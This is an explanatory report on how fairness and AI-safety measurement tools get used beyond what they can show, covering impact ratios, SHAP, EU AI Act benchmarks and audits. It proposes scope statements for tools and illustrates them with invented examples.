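| Code that runs on any data | Yes, by design | Argument, with one related observation |
| Convenience | Yes | Researchers observed it in 11 people |
| Gaps in the supply of tools | Yes, in a count of 390 tools | A few interview remarks |
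| Catalogues that don't vet | Yes | Argument |
| Legal duties without agreed measures | Yes, in the EU | One documented example |
| Commercial interest in a pass | Yes | Individual cases, with motives inferred |
| No feedback to developers | Yes, according to five interviews | Argument |

### Words with several meanings

Under Regulation B, a lender explains a refusal by giving the applicant the principal reasons for it. O'Shaughnessy describes a 2019 Illinois law that requires employers that use AI to evaluate video interviews to tell applicants before the interview how the AI works and what general types of characteristics it uses. Engineers mostly use explanation methods to find and correct faults in a model. If an employer runs one of these methods, such as SHAP, on a finished interview, the result comes too late for the Illinois notice and describes one applicant's score rather than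 the system.

O'Shaughnessy cites a 2019 survey in which 73 of 84 prominent AI strategy documents mentioned transparency or explainability. An official looking for software to meet such a goal will easily find some with the same word in its description. "Robustness" and "disparate impact" also have both legal and technical meanings.

Some evidence suggests that the vocabulary confuses people. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 people who audit AI systems or build tools for auditors, and several described a "culture or communications gap" between legal staff and engineers. Audit-AI's documentation wrongly presented 0.8 as a legal requirement in every field, which shows that at least one developer misread the law. But none of this work compares people who see a metric under a legal name with people who see it under a plain one.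 Without that experiment, which would be cheap to run, claims about how the wording affects people's choices rest mostly on argument.

### Code that runs on any data

Programmers try to write code that other people can reuse. A function that calculates an impact ratio needs a column of outcomes and a column of groups, so it runs equally well on job applicants in the United States and hospital patients in Japan, and it gives no error message when someone uses it to answer a different question.

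Fairlearn's documentation warns about the resulting mistake, which Selbst and colleagues named the portability trap in 2019. Their paper is an argument about how computer scientists work, and it does not estimate how often people make this mistake.

Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) made the closest observation in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*. They recruited 11 people who had met fairness problems at work but had never used a fairness toolkit. Each participant received data on about 650 pupils at Portuguese secondary schools and built a model to show who needed extra tutoring. Participants then explored two toolkits, AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, and tried to use one of them on their model while thinking aloud.

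Seven people had planned to predict a number for each pupil. When they learned that both toolkits gave more support for sorting people into categories, five changed their plan. One said they would have treated the task as classification from the start if the toolkits' limits had been clear.

This change can discard information that a school needs. Suppose the pass mark is 10 out of 20, and the original model predicts 9 for one pupil and 3 for another. A model that only sorts pupils into "needs help" and "doesn't" puts both in the same group, so a school with one tutoring place left can't tell which pupil has the lower predicted mark. The practitioners had changed the question to suit the tool. That supports the general idea behind the portability trap, although they changed the type of prediction rather than moving a tool between social settings.

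### Convenience

Most of the 11 copied their code from tutorials or the toolkits' documentation. Only one tried to reason about the consequences of choosing a particular metric or sensitive characteristic.

Programmers often copy example code, which does little harm when the code draws a chart. When they copy a fairness test, they also copy someone else's choice of metric, groups and threshold, such as the 0.8 in Aequitas's example report.

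The participants had only about half an hour to explore the toolkits, so they may have hurried, but they told the researchers they would do the same at work, where time is also short. In an accompanying online survey, 14 of the 24 people who answered the question said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem. Only 5 of 31 said their organisation had a defined process for fairness. A weakness of the survey is that only 21 of the 71 people who started it finished.

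Convenience is still the best supported of the eight causes, because Deng and colleagues watched people make the choice. But those people were first-time users doing an exercise, and an experienced auditor might behave differently. Nobody knows how much copied code ends up in published audits.

### Gaps in the supply of tools

Ojewale and colleagues also collected 390 tools that auditors use or could use, and sorted them by stage of an audit.

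| Stage | Tools |
|---|---|
| Setting and managing standards | 184 |
| Analysing performance | 116 |
| Discovering harms | 43 |
| Collecting data | 42 |
| Campaigning for change after an audit | 13 |
| Getting access to models and data | 12 |
| Communicating results | 2 |

A second set of totals in the same paper is up to ten higher for some stages, which doesn't affect the pattern. The stage totals add up to more than 390, presumably because some tools serve several purposes.

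The supply of tools is also uneven within the stages. The tools for analysing performance include 63 for accuracy or safety, 33 for explainability and 27 for fairness, but only two for qualitative analysis. Ojewale and colleagues add that these performance tools often don't check whether the system works at all. The researchers searched hardest where they had found the fewest tools, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the gaps. However, they searched in English, and most of the tools they found came from Western organisations.

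It is harder to show that the gaps push auditors towards the wrong tool. One interviewee from a civil society group wanted guidance on "the non-fairness components of an audit". But many interviewees adapted existing software or wrote their own when they found nothing suitable, so an auditor still has options when tools are lacking. The interviewees came mainly from the researchers' own contacts, and 22 of the 27 interviews were with people in North America.

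Ojewale and colleagues also cite a survey of 152 audit practitioners by Costanza-Chock and colleagues. Of those surveyed, 62% had used existing tools such as AI Fairness 360, but only 7% followed a standardised framework for the whole audit. Most of these auditors therefore had to work out, alone or with a client, which question each tool was meant to answer.

### Catalogues that don't vet

Like the OECD's catalogue, the searchable database published by Ojewale and colleagues lists tools without testing them. It gives each tool's licence, format, intended users, the systems it was meant for, and the type of organisation behind it. It also includes signs of popularity, such as GitHub activity and academic citations. None of this information shows whether a tool measures what its makers say it does.

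The study set out to map the field, so this isn't a fault in it. But its interviewees wanted better vetting, and one said they were "still not convinced of the validity" of some of the methods in use. SHAP was the most popular performance tool on GitHub, so anyone who picked from the database by popularity would find it near the top despite its limits.

The claim that catalogues spread unsuitable tools is plausible but untested, because nobody appears to have tracked users from reading a catalogue entry to making a decision. The OECD could start by asking people who visit an entry what they intend to use the tool for, then asking six months later what they did.

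### Legal duties without agreed measures

The EU AI Act sets out what developers must achieve and leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one of these standards is presumed to comply with the part of the Act it covers. Until a standard exists, anyone who wants to measure compliance has to choose how to do it.

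*COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) translates the EU AI Act's requirements into technical ones and matches these with existing benchmarks where possible. The team, from two universities and the company LatticeFlow AI, then scored 12 language models. Three of the pairings show how large the gap between a requirement and its benchmark can be.

| What the Act asks for | What the benchmark measures | What a good score leaves open |
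|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Whether answers to multiple-choice questions get worse when the wording includes spelling errors, dialect or paraphrase | Whether the whole system copes with faults |
| Output that users can interpret | Whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right | Why the model gave an answer |
| No discriminatory impact | Whether the model's judgements about people's income depend on their sex | How the model treats job applicants or patients |

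The second pairing is the weakest. A model that answers 70% of questions correctly, and says it is 70% sure every time, would get a perfect score without explaining any of its answers. Guldimann and colleagues concede that the measure misses "certain aspects of full interpretability". They chose it because most methods of examining a large model's internals didn't scale well enough for realistic use. They treat explainability as a separate requirement, for which they found no adequate tool and gave no score. They also warn that COMPL-AI isn't official auditing software and that its results have no legal force.

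Despite the warnings, a weak test still affects the totals. All 12 models scored at least 0.99 for protecting users' privacy, because the test couldn't detect memorised personal data in any of them. GPT-4 Turbo's overall score was 0.84, but it would have been 0.80 without the privacy category.

The official standards for high-risk AI systems are late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission requested them in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. That October, the two bodies responsible, CEN and CENELEC (2025), adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work. EU lawmakers have since postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were missing. The rules will apply to uses such as credit scoring from December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from August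 2028.

The first harmonised standard appeared in the EU's Official Journal in October 2026. It covers quality management, and the others are still in development. In *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, Napolitano (2026) reports that a draft on bias, prEN 18283, opened for public comment the same month, and expects the draft's interpretation of fairness to shape what compliance means in practice. In November, the European Ombudsman announced that it had asked the Commission to make the drafting more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

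Because of the postponement, no developer of a high-risk system has to prove compliance with these requirements yet, so COMPL-AI shows what researchers chose in anticipation of a duty. For general-purpose models, the duty came before the standards. The Act's chapter on them has applied since August 2025, but the Commission hadn't requested any standards by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research. The Commission refers developers to a code of practice, which doesn't carry the presumption of compliance that standards would.

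However, finding discrimination doesn't always require an agreed measure. Napolitano describes how, in 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights and France's equalities regulator both found that Facebook's delivery of job adverts was discriminatory, after the campaign group Global Witness investigated who was shown the adverts. Agreeing on a measure also doesn't stop people from drawing conclusions that the results can't support, as happens with audits under New York's hiring law, which specifies exactly what auditors must calculate.

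### Commercial interest in a pass

Companies that sell AI systems benefit from a good result, and so do the auditors they pay. HireVue publicised its audit without the scope its auditors had stated, and one New York auditor gave passes based on very little data. An interviewee in *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) thought companies often publicise safety benchmarks "as a part of PR campaign". One of Ojewale and colleagues' interviewees complained that companies usually give access only to auditors willing to say nice things about the technology.

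O'Shaughnessy suggests that Regulation B may have created a market for tools designed to satisfy it. Vendors in that market have a reason to promise that their software meets the legal requirement, whether or not its explanations help borrowers.

These examples show that a motive exists and that some companies made claims that suited it, but not whether anyone meant to mislead. A marketing department can misread an audit in good faith, and New York City's consumer department, which had nothing to sell, also did a poor job of checking published audits. A better test would give the same system and data to auditors paid by the vendor and auditors paid by a public body, then compare how far each group's conclusions went beyond its measurements.

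### No feedback to developers

Between November 2025 and January 2026, Li and colleagues interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, four of them in industry, for about an hour each. The developers often didn't know how other people used their benchmarks, or whether anyone did. One had put a benchmark on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, and presented it at a conference, but couldn't tell whether other companies had adopted it. This developer had meant to keep improving the benchmark but lost the incentive. Only one of the five updated a benchmark regularly.

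The interviewees in industry didn't rely on published benchmarks for their own safety decisions. They used evidence that outsiders rarely see: internal tests, usage records, user feedback, and deliberate attempts to make the system fail.

If a bank approves a financial chatbot because of its score on a toxicity benchmark, the benchmark's developer can't object without hearing about it. The five interviews don't test the argument that this missing feedback leads to misuse. Li and colleagues recruited mainly through their own networks and social media, so their sample can't show how common the problem is. Even a warning from the developer may not prevent misuse, as Google DeepMind's use of BBQ's unambiguous questions showed.

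### From a research paper to an audit

The impact ratio is an example of how several of these causes can combine. Its route from an American hiring rule into official advice for banks is well documented except for the last step.

| Step | Documented link |
|---|---|
| Rule to research paper | In 2015, Feldman and colleagues turned the four-fifths rule into a formula |
| Research paper to toolkit | AI Fairness 360 includes an algorithm that cites their paper, and suggested a threshold of 0.8 |
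| Toolkit to guidance | Singapore's financial regulator named AI Fairness 360 and the four-fifths rule in its 2022 Veritas guidance |
| Guidance to audit | None for a particular audit |

An auditor may well have tested a Singaporean bank's model against the 0.8 threshold after reading Veritas, but none of these sources documents a case. The survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues shows that auditors use such toolkits, but not that official guidance led them to.

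Auditors can also get the threshold from their clients, as the New York interviews showed. Removing the four-fifths rule from official guidance might therefore have little effect on audits, at least where clients already ask for it.

SHAP took a shorter route, from Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper to a software package that Singapore built into AI Verify. Anyone who runs that component gets SHAP values without choosing the method. But a company can run AI Verify on its own system, so the result may be a self-test rather than an independent audit.

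### Whether users already know the limits

People may understand their tools well and still use a weak measure because a law requires a number or a client or manager wants one. Most of the eight causes apply only to people who misunderstand their tools or have never thought about them.

COMPL-AI's developers explained what was wrong with their measure of interpretability and used it anyway. In interviews from 2025 cited by Li and colleagues, Hardy and colleagues found that people who use benchmarks at work generally know the benchmarks' limitations and often consider benchmarks insufficient for making decisions. In Deng and colleagues' survey, 22 of 24 people said that stakeholder demand was important in deciding whether to test for fairness.

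Other evidence points to misunderstanding. Seven of the 11 practitioners in Deng and colleagues' study tried to make their model fair by removing or ignoring characteristics such as sex. None of the seven considered that other information about a pupil could act as a substitute for those characteristics. They had nothing to gain from the mistake, and no regulator was asking them for a score. Both explanations are probably right for different people, with benchmark specialists more likely than beginners to know a tool's limits.

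An experiment could separate the effect of not knowing a measure's limits from the effect of having to report a score. Suppose 400 auditors receive the same lending data, with no record of who repaid, and must report whether the lending model is fair. Half of them first read a page on what an impact ratio can't show. Within each half, 100 auditors must enter a fairness score, and the other 100 may write "no suitable measure" instead. The table gives invented figures for the share of each group who would call the model fair because of its impact ratio.

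| | Auditors don't know the limits | Auditors know, but need a number |
|---|---|---|
| Score required, no warning | 80% | 80% |
| Score required, warning | 30% | 80% |
| Score optional, no warning | 80% | 30% |
| Score optional, warning | 30% | 30% |

The auditors lacked information if the warning makes the difference, but they already had it if the option to give no score does. Both would probably have some effect, and auditors who know they are in a study may be more careful than usual.

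Company records offer an easier way to test whether people misunderstood a measure or knew it was weak. People who know a measure is weak will sometimes say so in drafts and emails, so an investigator could check whether the published version of a report leaves out caveats that were in the internal version. If the internal version had no caveats, misunderstanding is more likely, and a clear warning attached to the tool might help. If someone removed the caveats, another warning would probably be removed too, so whoever demands the score would have to accept "no suitable measure" as an answer.

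## Writing down what a tool can be used for

A scope statement is a written account of what people may and may not conclude from a tool or a result. It can be a page of a toolkit's documentation, a section of a benchmark paper or the front page of an audit report. Its most important lines should also appear next to any reported number, because people copy numbers into slides and reports without the documentation.

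### What the statement should contain

The table lists the fields of a good scope statement beside the nearest part of an American prescription-drug label.

| Field | What to write | Nearest part of a drug label |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered | The question that the result can help to settle | Indications and usage |
| Quantity computed | The calculation, in a sentence or two | Description |
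| Population and conditions | The people, data, languages and settings that somebody has tested | Use in specific populations |
| Supporting evidence | The studies that tested this reading of the result, or "none" | Clinical studies |
| Uses ruled out | Conclusions that the result is known not to support | Contraindications |
| Threshold | What a pass means, who chose the line and why | Dosage |
| Known failures | Cases in which the result misled people | Warnings and precautions |
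| Funder | Who paid for the tool and for the tests of it | Manufacturer's name only |
| Version and review date | Which release this describes, and when someone will check it again | Date of last revision |

The FDA reviews the wording of drug labels, but nobody does the same for the documentation of fairness metrics, so a developer can write "validated" without having tested anything. Developers should therefore name the studies in the evidence field, or write "none" if there are none, which is more useful to a buyer than a general statement of commitment to fairness.

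### Existing formats

Today's formats for documenting tools descend from two proposals for documenting data sets and models. Datasheets, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, describe where a data set came from, what it contains and which tasks it suits. Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, describe a trained model, including its test results and the uses its developers consider out of scope. Developers can explain in a model card why they chose a metric, but anyone who wants to use that metric on another model has to justify it again.

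*BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for describing language-model benchmarks, with entries for limitations, out-of-scope uses and how to interpret a score. These cover much of a scope statement, but the paper's examples are less helpful. The only out-of-scope use on the example card for BBQ, the question set about bias, is "Deploying models without addressing biases". That is sensible advice, but it wouldn't have stopped a developer from reporting BBQ accuracy alone as evidence that a model is unbiased. A better entry would list that use as out of scope.

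The template's "validation" entry is also narrower than its name suggests, since it covers only quality checks on the benchmark's reliability. On the example card for RealToxicityPrompts, which tests whether models produce toxic text, the entry lists Perspective API, but that classifier produces the toxicity scores, so it can't also confirm them.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents. Under STREAM, a developer states which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and what finding would prove its overall conclusion wrong. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publish that body's confirmation instead. McCaslin and colleagues state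 that the standard covers the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the tests or the conclusions about risk.

One missing detail can change how a reader understands a result. OpenAI ran its o3 model on the Virology Capabilities Test, in which models troubleshoot laboratory problems, using a version with one correct answer per question. Both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59% (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*). SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's report named the format but didn't warn that an easier format might hide a difference between models, though SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended method.

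Reed and colleagues ran into the same difficulty themselves. They added human experts' scores to a chart of results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for comparison, but the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than the model had. The caption discloses this, but anyone who sees a copy of the chart without the caption will overrate the model.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a format for audits in which auditors report who they are, what they tested and how, what access they had, who paid them and who reviewed the work. They would also state their assumptions and what would make the findings obsolete, such as substantial further training of the model or its use in a new setting. A vendor that retrained its hiring software could then no longer advertise last year's audit as a description of the current product.

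All these formats depend on somebody filling in a form. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) instead describes software that collects published results and joins them to any existing documentation. A reader can see who reported a score, which test settings are missing and whether anyone else got a different result. For example, three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. Some disagreements the software flags may be false alarms, because it matched benchmark names correctly in only 77% of a test sample.

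Evaluation Cards don't include a judgment of whether a score is good enough for a particular use. Ghosh and colleagues left this out deliberately because the answer depends on the country and the setting. They also warn that a developer might present a complete card as proof of a rigorous test, when it shows only that the documentation is complete.

| Format | Uses ruled out | Meaning of a score | Funding | When the result goes out of date |
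|---|---|---|---|---|
| BenchmarkCards | Yes | A guide to score ranges | No | No |
| STREAM | No separate entry | Results that rule a capability in or out | No | No |
| Audit Cards | As limits on what auditors can claim | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation Cards | Where the benchmark's documentation has them | Mainly how to read the scale | Only whether the model's developer reported the score | Whether the benchmark is still maintained |

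None of the four formats was designed for a fairness toolkit. The closest precedent comes from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by several technology companies. According to Kaye and Dixon, it examined 152 tools for explaining AI systems and in 2022 published a way to document them along 22 dimensions, such as a tool's intended users and the data used to build it.

NIST's 2023 framework already recommends recording the main content of a scope statement, including which risks an organisation can't measure, which tools it used for testing, and how far the results apply outside the tested conditions. It also recommends checking whether the metrics work. The framework is voluntary and has no standard form for recording this information. The four-stage method for building an assessment in NIST's draft AI 200-2 could supply the material for such a form.

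### An example for the disparate impact metric

This statement describes the disparate impact metric in an invented toolkit.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question answered | How do two groups' rates of favourable decisions compare in this data set? |
| Quantity computed | The first group's rate divided by the second group's. The user chooses the groups and decides which outcome is favourable. |
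| Population and conditions | Any table with one yes-or-no decision per person and a recorded group for everyone. |
| Supporting evidence | Automated tests confirm the arithmetic. We know of no study showing that a particular ratio means a model is fair. |
| Uses ruled out | Showing that a model is fair or lawful. Comparing error rates. Judging whether the people refused should have been approved. |
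| Threshold | None. The common choice of 0.8 comes from 1978 guidelines on American hiring, where agencies used it to decide which employers to examine. |
| Known failures | In small groups, chance alone can produce a low ratio. When refusals are rare, the ratio stays near 1 even if one group is refused twice as often. Merging several groups can hide a gap. |
| Funder | The toolkit's developer, which also sells credit-scoring software. |
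| Version and review date | Version 2.1, reviewed on 1 December 2026. Next review by December 2027, or when the American guidelines change. |

The software could also print a short warning with each result. For the earlier example of a lender that approved 90% of men and 75% of women, supposing that 600 men and 400 women applied, the output might be:

> The model approved 75% of women (300 of 400) and 90% of men (540 of 600), so it refused 25% of women and 10% of men. The ratio of women's approval rate to men's is 0.83, with a 95% interval of 0.78 to 0.89. This compares approval rates only and does not show whether the model is fair or lawful, or whether the people refused would have repaid. The comparison uses no pass mark.

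Most of this message changes with the data, so regular users have a reason to keep reading it. It gives the refusal rates, which the ratio hides. The interval includes 0.8, so a user who applies that threshold can see that the lender hasn't clearly passed.

A programmer can easily discard a printed message, so the function could return the rates and the number of people with the ratio, and write all of them into any file the user exports. Somebody can still type "0.83" into a slide, but an auditor can ask for the original output.

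### An example for a harmful-request benchmark

A statement for a benchmark needs more detail about the scorer. The next statement is for the company that wrote 200 requests for help with fraud, had a judge model rate its chatbot's responses from 1 to 5, and reported that 95% were safe. The results of the staff review are invented too.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question answered | How often does the chatbot give substantial help with these 200 requests? |
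| Quantity computed | The share of responses that the judge rates 1, 2 or 3. The chatbot answers each request once. |
| Population and conditions | Single messages in English, written by our staff. Standard settings, with no access to the web or other tools. |
| Supporting evidence | Staff read all 200 responses and agreed with the judge on 194. Nobody has tested whether the score predicts fraud by real users. |
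| Uses ruled out | Calling the chatbot safe. Claims about other harms, other languages or longer conversations. Comparisons with scores from a different judge. |
| Threshold | Ratings of 4 and 5 count as unsafe, because at 4 a response contains steps that someone could follow. If 3 also counted, the score would be 75%. |
| Known failures | The judge passed 6 responses that staff considered unsafe. A chatbot too weak to plan a fraud would score well. |
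| What would overturn a good result | Testers get help with the same frauds by rewording the requests or continuing the conversation. |
| Funder | The company that sells the chatbot. |
| Version and review date | Requests 1.2, judge version of 3 November 2026. The result lapses when the chatbot, the judge or its instructions change. |

The staff review shows why the evidence field needs counts. The judge found 10 unsafe responses among the 200, and staff found those 10 and another 6. The judge and staff therefore agreed on 194 responses, or 97%, but the judge missed 6 of the 16 unsafe ones. By the staff's count, the chatbot's score is 92%, not 95%.

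The row on overturning a good result comes from STREAM and gives outsiders something specific to try. Yu and colleagues recommend similar openness about a tool's limits. For example, the developers of a jailbreak benchmark would state that it doesn't cover manipulation over several messages. They also advise writing "observed frequency" instead of "probability", because readers may take a probability as a forecast of what will happen in use.

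### What to refuse without a statement

Developers have little reason to write this documentation unless someone rejects tools that lack it. Kaye and Dixon want the hosts of tool catalogues to require robust documentation before listing any tool, however simple. They adapted the OECD catalogue's structure into a ten-part framework, which includes the context of use, the intended users, evidence of validity and reliability, and a notice of funding and conflicts of interest. They also want developers to publish test results that non-experts can understand, including results from deliberate attempts to make a tool fail.

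The framework has no separate entry for uses to avoid or for the source of a threshold. It should have both, because banks and hospitals adopted the four-fifths rule largely through default settings.

A strict rule would keep out some good tools from small research groups that lack the time for paperwork. A host could list these tools separately as "untested". But it should not present a tool as a way to achieve fairness or safety unless the developers can state what the tool computes and what evidence connects the result to that goal.

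Public buyers have more power than catalogue hosts because vendors have to answer their questions to win the contract. A procurement officer who receives a fairness score should reject it unless the vendor names the metric, data, threshold and product version. The officer also has to judge whether the metric suits the decision. Chile's standard bidding terms of December 2022 gave purchasing agencies this duty.

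The duty is no longer binding. Kaye (2024), in *AI Governance on the Ground*, reports that the bidding template was mandatory for about a year, until the procurement agency, ChileCompra, revoked it in December 2023 because of a new procurement law. A directive from the same month offers similar guidance but isn't binding. Its advice, as described in Open Contracting Partnership's *Best practices in procuring AI* (2025), is to start from the problem, ask whether AI is the right solution and check the quality of the data. ChileCompra updated the directive in March 2026, and OECD's *Public Procurement Directive No. 44/2026 for Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2026) still describes the contents as recommendations.

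Chile's social security agency used the template while it was in force. The agency decides roughly 200,000 medical claims a year, many of them from people on low incomes who need their wages during sick leave. It bought a model to speed up claims and an audit of another model it already used. GobLab, a university laboratory, helped evaluate both models with several metrics, including disparate impact.

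Moya, who manages the agency's technology projects, told Kaye that people can use a reassuring fairness assessment to argue for automating the decision entirely. That would be a serious off-label use, because a comparison of approval rates doesn't show what would happen without human reviewers. The agency could add "deciding whether to remove human review" to the uses it rules out.

Auditors should also refuse to sign a sentence that goes beyond the scope of the test behind it, or to rely on a benchmark whose scorer is secret. Brundage and colleagues would let a leading AI company publish a redacted version of its audit, while its board and, in some cases, regulators receive the full report. They also recommend that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, which would give buyers a reason to ask for the scope.

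### Whether documentation changes what people do

Developers often leave documentation incomplete, and the gaps tend to be in the parts that matter most for judging whether a tool suits a particular use. In 2024, Liang and colleagues published an analysis of about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often.

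Reports on the most capable models have similar gaps. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 of them from 0 (nothing reported) to 2 (comprehensive) on each part of an audit card. The average was 0.86 overall, but only 0.56 for assumptions, 0.35 for the auditors' access and resources, and 0.15 for how the auditors were chosen and paid. Reed and colleagues compared three reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. They chose these reports partly because they were unusually detailed. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met in full or in part by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. No report included an example question from a benchmark or a description of what result would have proved its conclusion wrong. The reports came out before STREAM did, so the comparison shows the need for a standard but doesn't test whether STREAM works.

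Ghosh and colleagues found that the median benchmark in their collection had documentation that was only 10.7% complete (3 of 28 fields). This is mostly because their software had found a benchmark card for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, documentation was 93% complete for those with a card and 11% for the rest. A benchmark without a card in this database may still have its limits described well in its original paper.

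Their results on test settings are more informative. In 180 cases, a model's developer and an outside organisation had both reported a score for the model on the same benchmark. The outside organisations supplied 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the developers supplied none.

There is much less evidence about readers. The best comes from a datasheet experiment in 2021, in which Karen Boyd asked 23 machine-learning engineers to think aloud while they worked with a data set with deliberate ethical problems. She gave 11 of them a datasheet. Those 11 opened it, and they raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the others. The sample is small, and mentioning a problem is different from refusing to use the data, but the experiment is some evidence that some engineers do read documentation.

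Other studies provide less direct evidence. Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and downloads then tended to rise. That may mean people trusted the models more, whether or not the models suited their purposes. Sokol and colleagues interviewed ten users, six of them PhD students, and showed them a benchmark card. Most thought such cards would help them choose a benchmark. Nearly all wanted an example question, an item missing from every report that Reed and colleagues examined. These are opinions about a card shown in an interview, so they don't establish whether people would use one in practice.

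The only evidence here about compulsory documentation comes from Chile. Moya believes that the mandatory template made suppliers analyse and document the effects of their systems, and admits that it also pushed the agency to spend time on ethical questions despite tight deadlines. GobLab's acting director told Open Contracting Partnership that many vendors, including large ones, didn't know the requirements, and that GobLab had to write guides for them. The template also gave price more weight than responsible use of AI. One official's account can't establish that the template improved decisions, but it fits the rest of the evidence, in which developers left the hardest fields blank when nobody required an answer.

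A toolkit's developers could test the printed warning on real work by showing it to a random half of consenting users and comparing the two groups' reports.

### Unread limits, unforeseen uses and blame

The main limit belongs in the overview, because many readers will never reach the limitations section. One person Sokol and colleagues interviewed said that reading a benchmark's overview and the description of its data "would be enough for me to decide". The default view of an Evaluation Card includes a summary of what the benchmark measures, its main caveat and whom it is for. For the same reason, the labels of newer American prescription drugs, which can run to dozens of pages, begin with a summary of about half a page.

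Better placement of the statement of a tool's limits won't stop every misuse. Google DeepMind misused BBQ even though its limits were clearly stated. In such cases, the statement is most useful to whoever is evaluating the resulting claim, because they can quote it when rejecting the claim.

Developers also object that they can't foresee every use, but they don't need to, because any use they don't list as tested is untested by default. Feldman and colleagues, for example, could hardly have listed every bank and hospital that might adopt their formula, but they could have stated what they had tested. The list of ruled-out uses can then be short and contain only mistakes that people are known to make. American rules on drug labels similarly require contraindications to be based on known hazards, not theoretical ones. Developers can add new misuses at the next review if users have a way to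 report them, which benchmark developers often don't provide. A user who has evidence for a new purpose can still go ahead, and under the testing *Standards* would be responsible for justifying it.

The most serious objection to writing down what a tool can be used for is that a long disclaimer protects the developer and leaves the user with the blame. Some disclaimers do little else. AI Verify's general warning that a pass is no guarantee applies to any test and gives the user nothing to check. A specific warning, such as "When refusals are rare, this ratio stays near 1", is more useful because a bank that reads it can check its own refusal rates.

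A developer who ships a default threshold of 0.8 remains responsible for that choice, whatever the documentation says. A specific statement of what a tool can be used for can also make a vendor easier to hold to account. If a company advertises its hiring software as unbiased based on a metric whose documentation rules out that conclusion, a regulator can compare the advertisement with the documentation, and the company can't easily claim that nobody knew.
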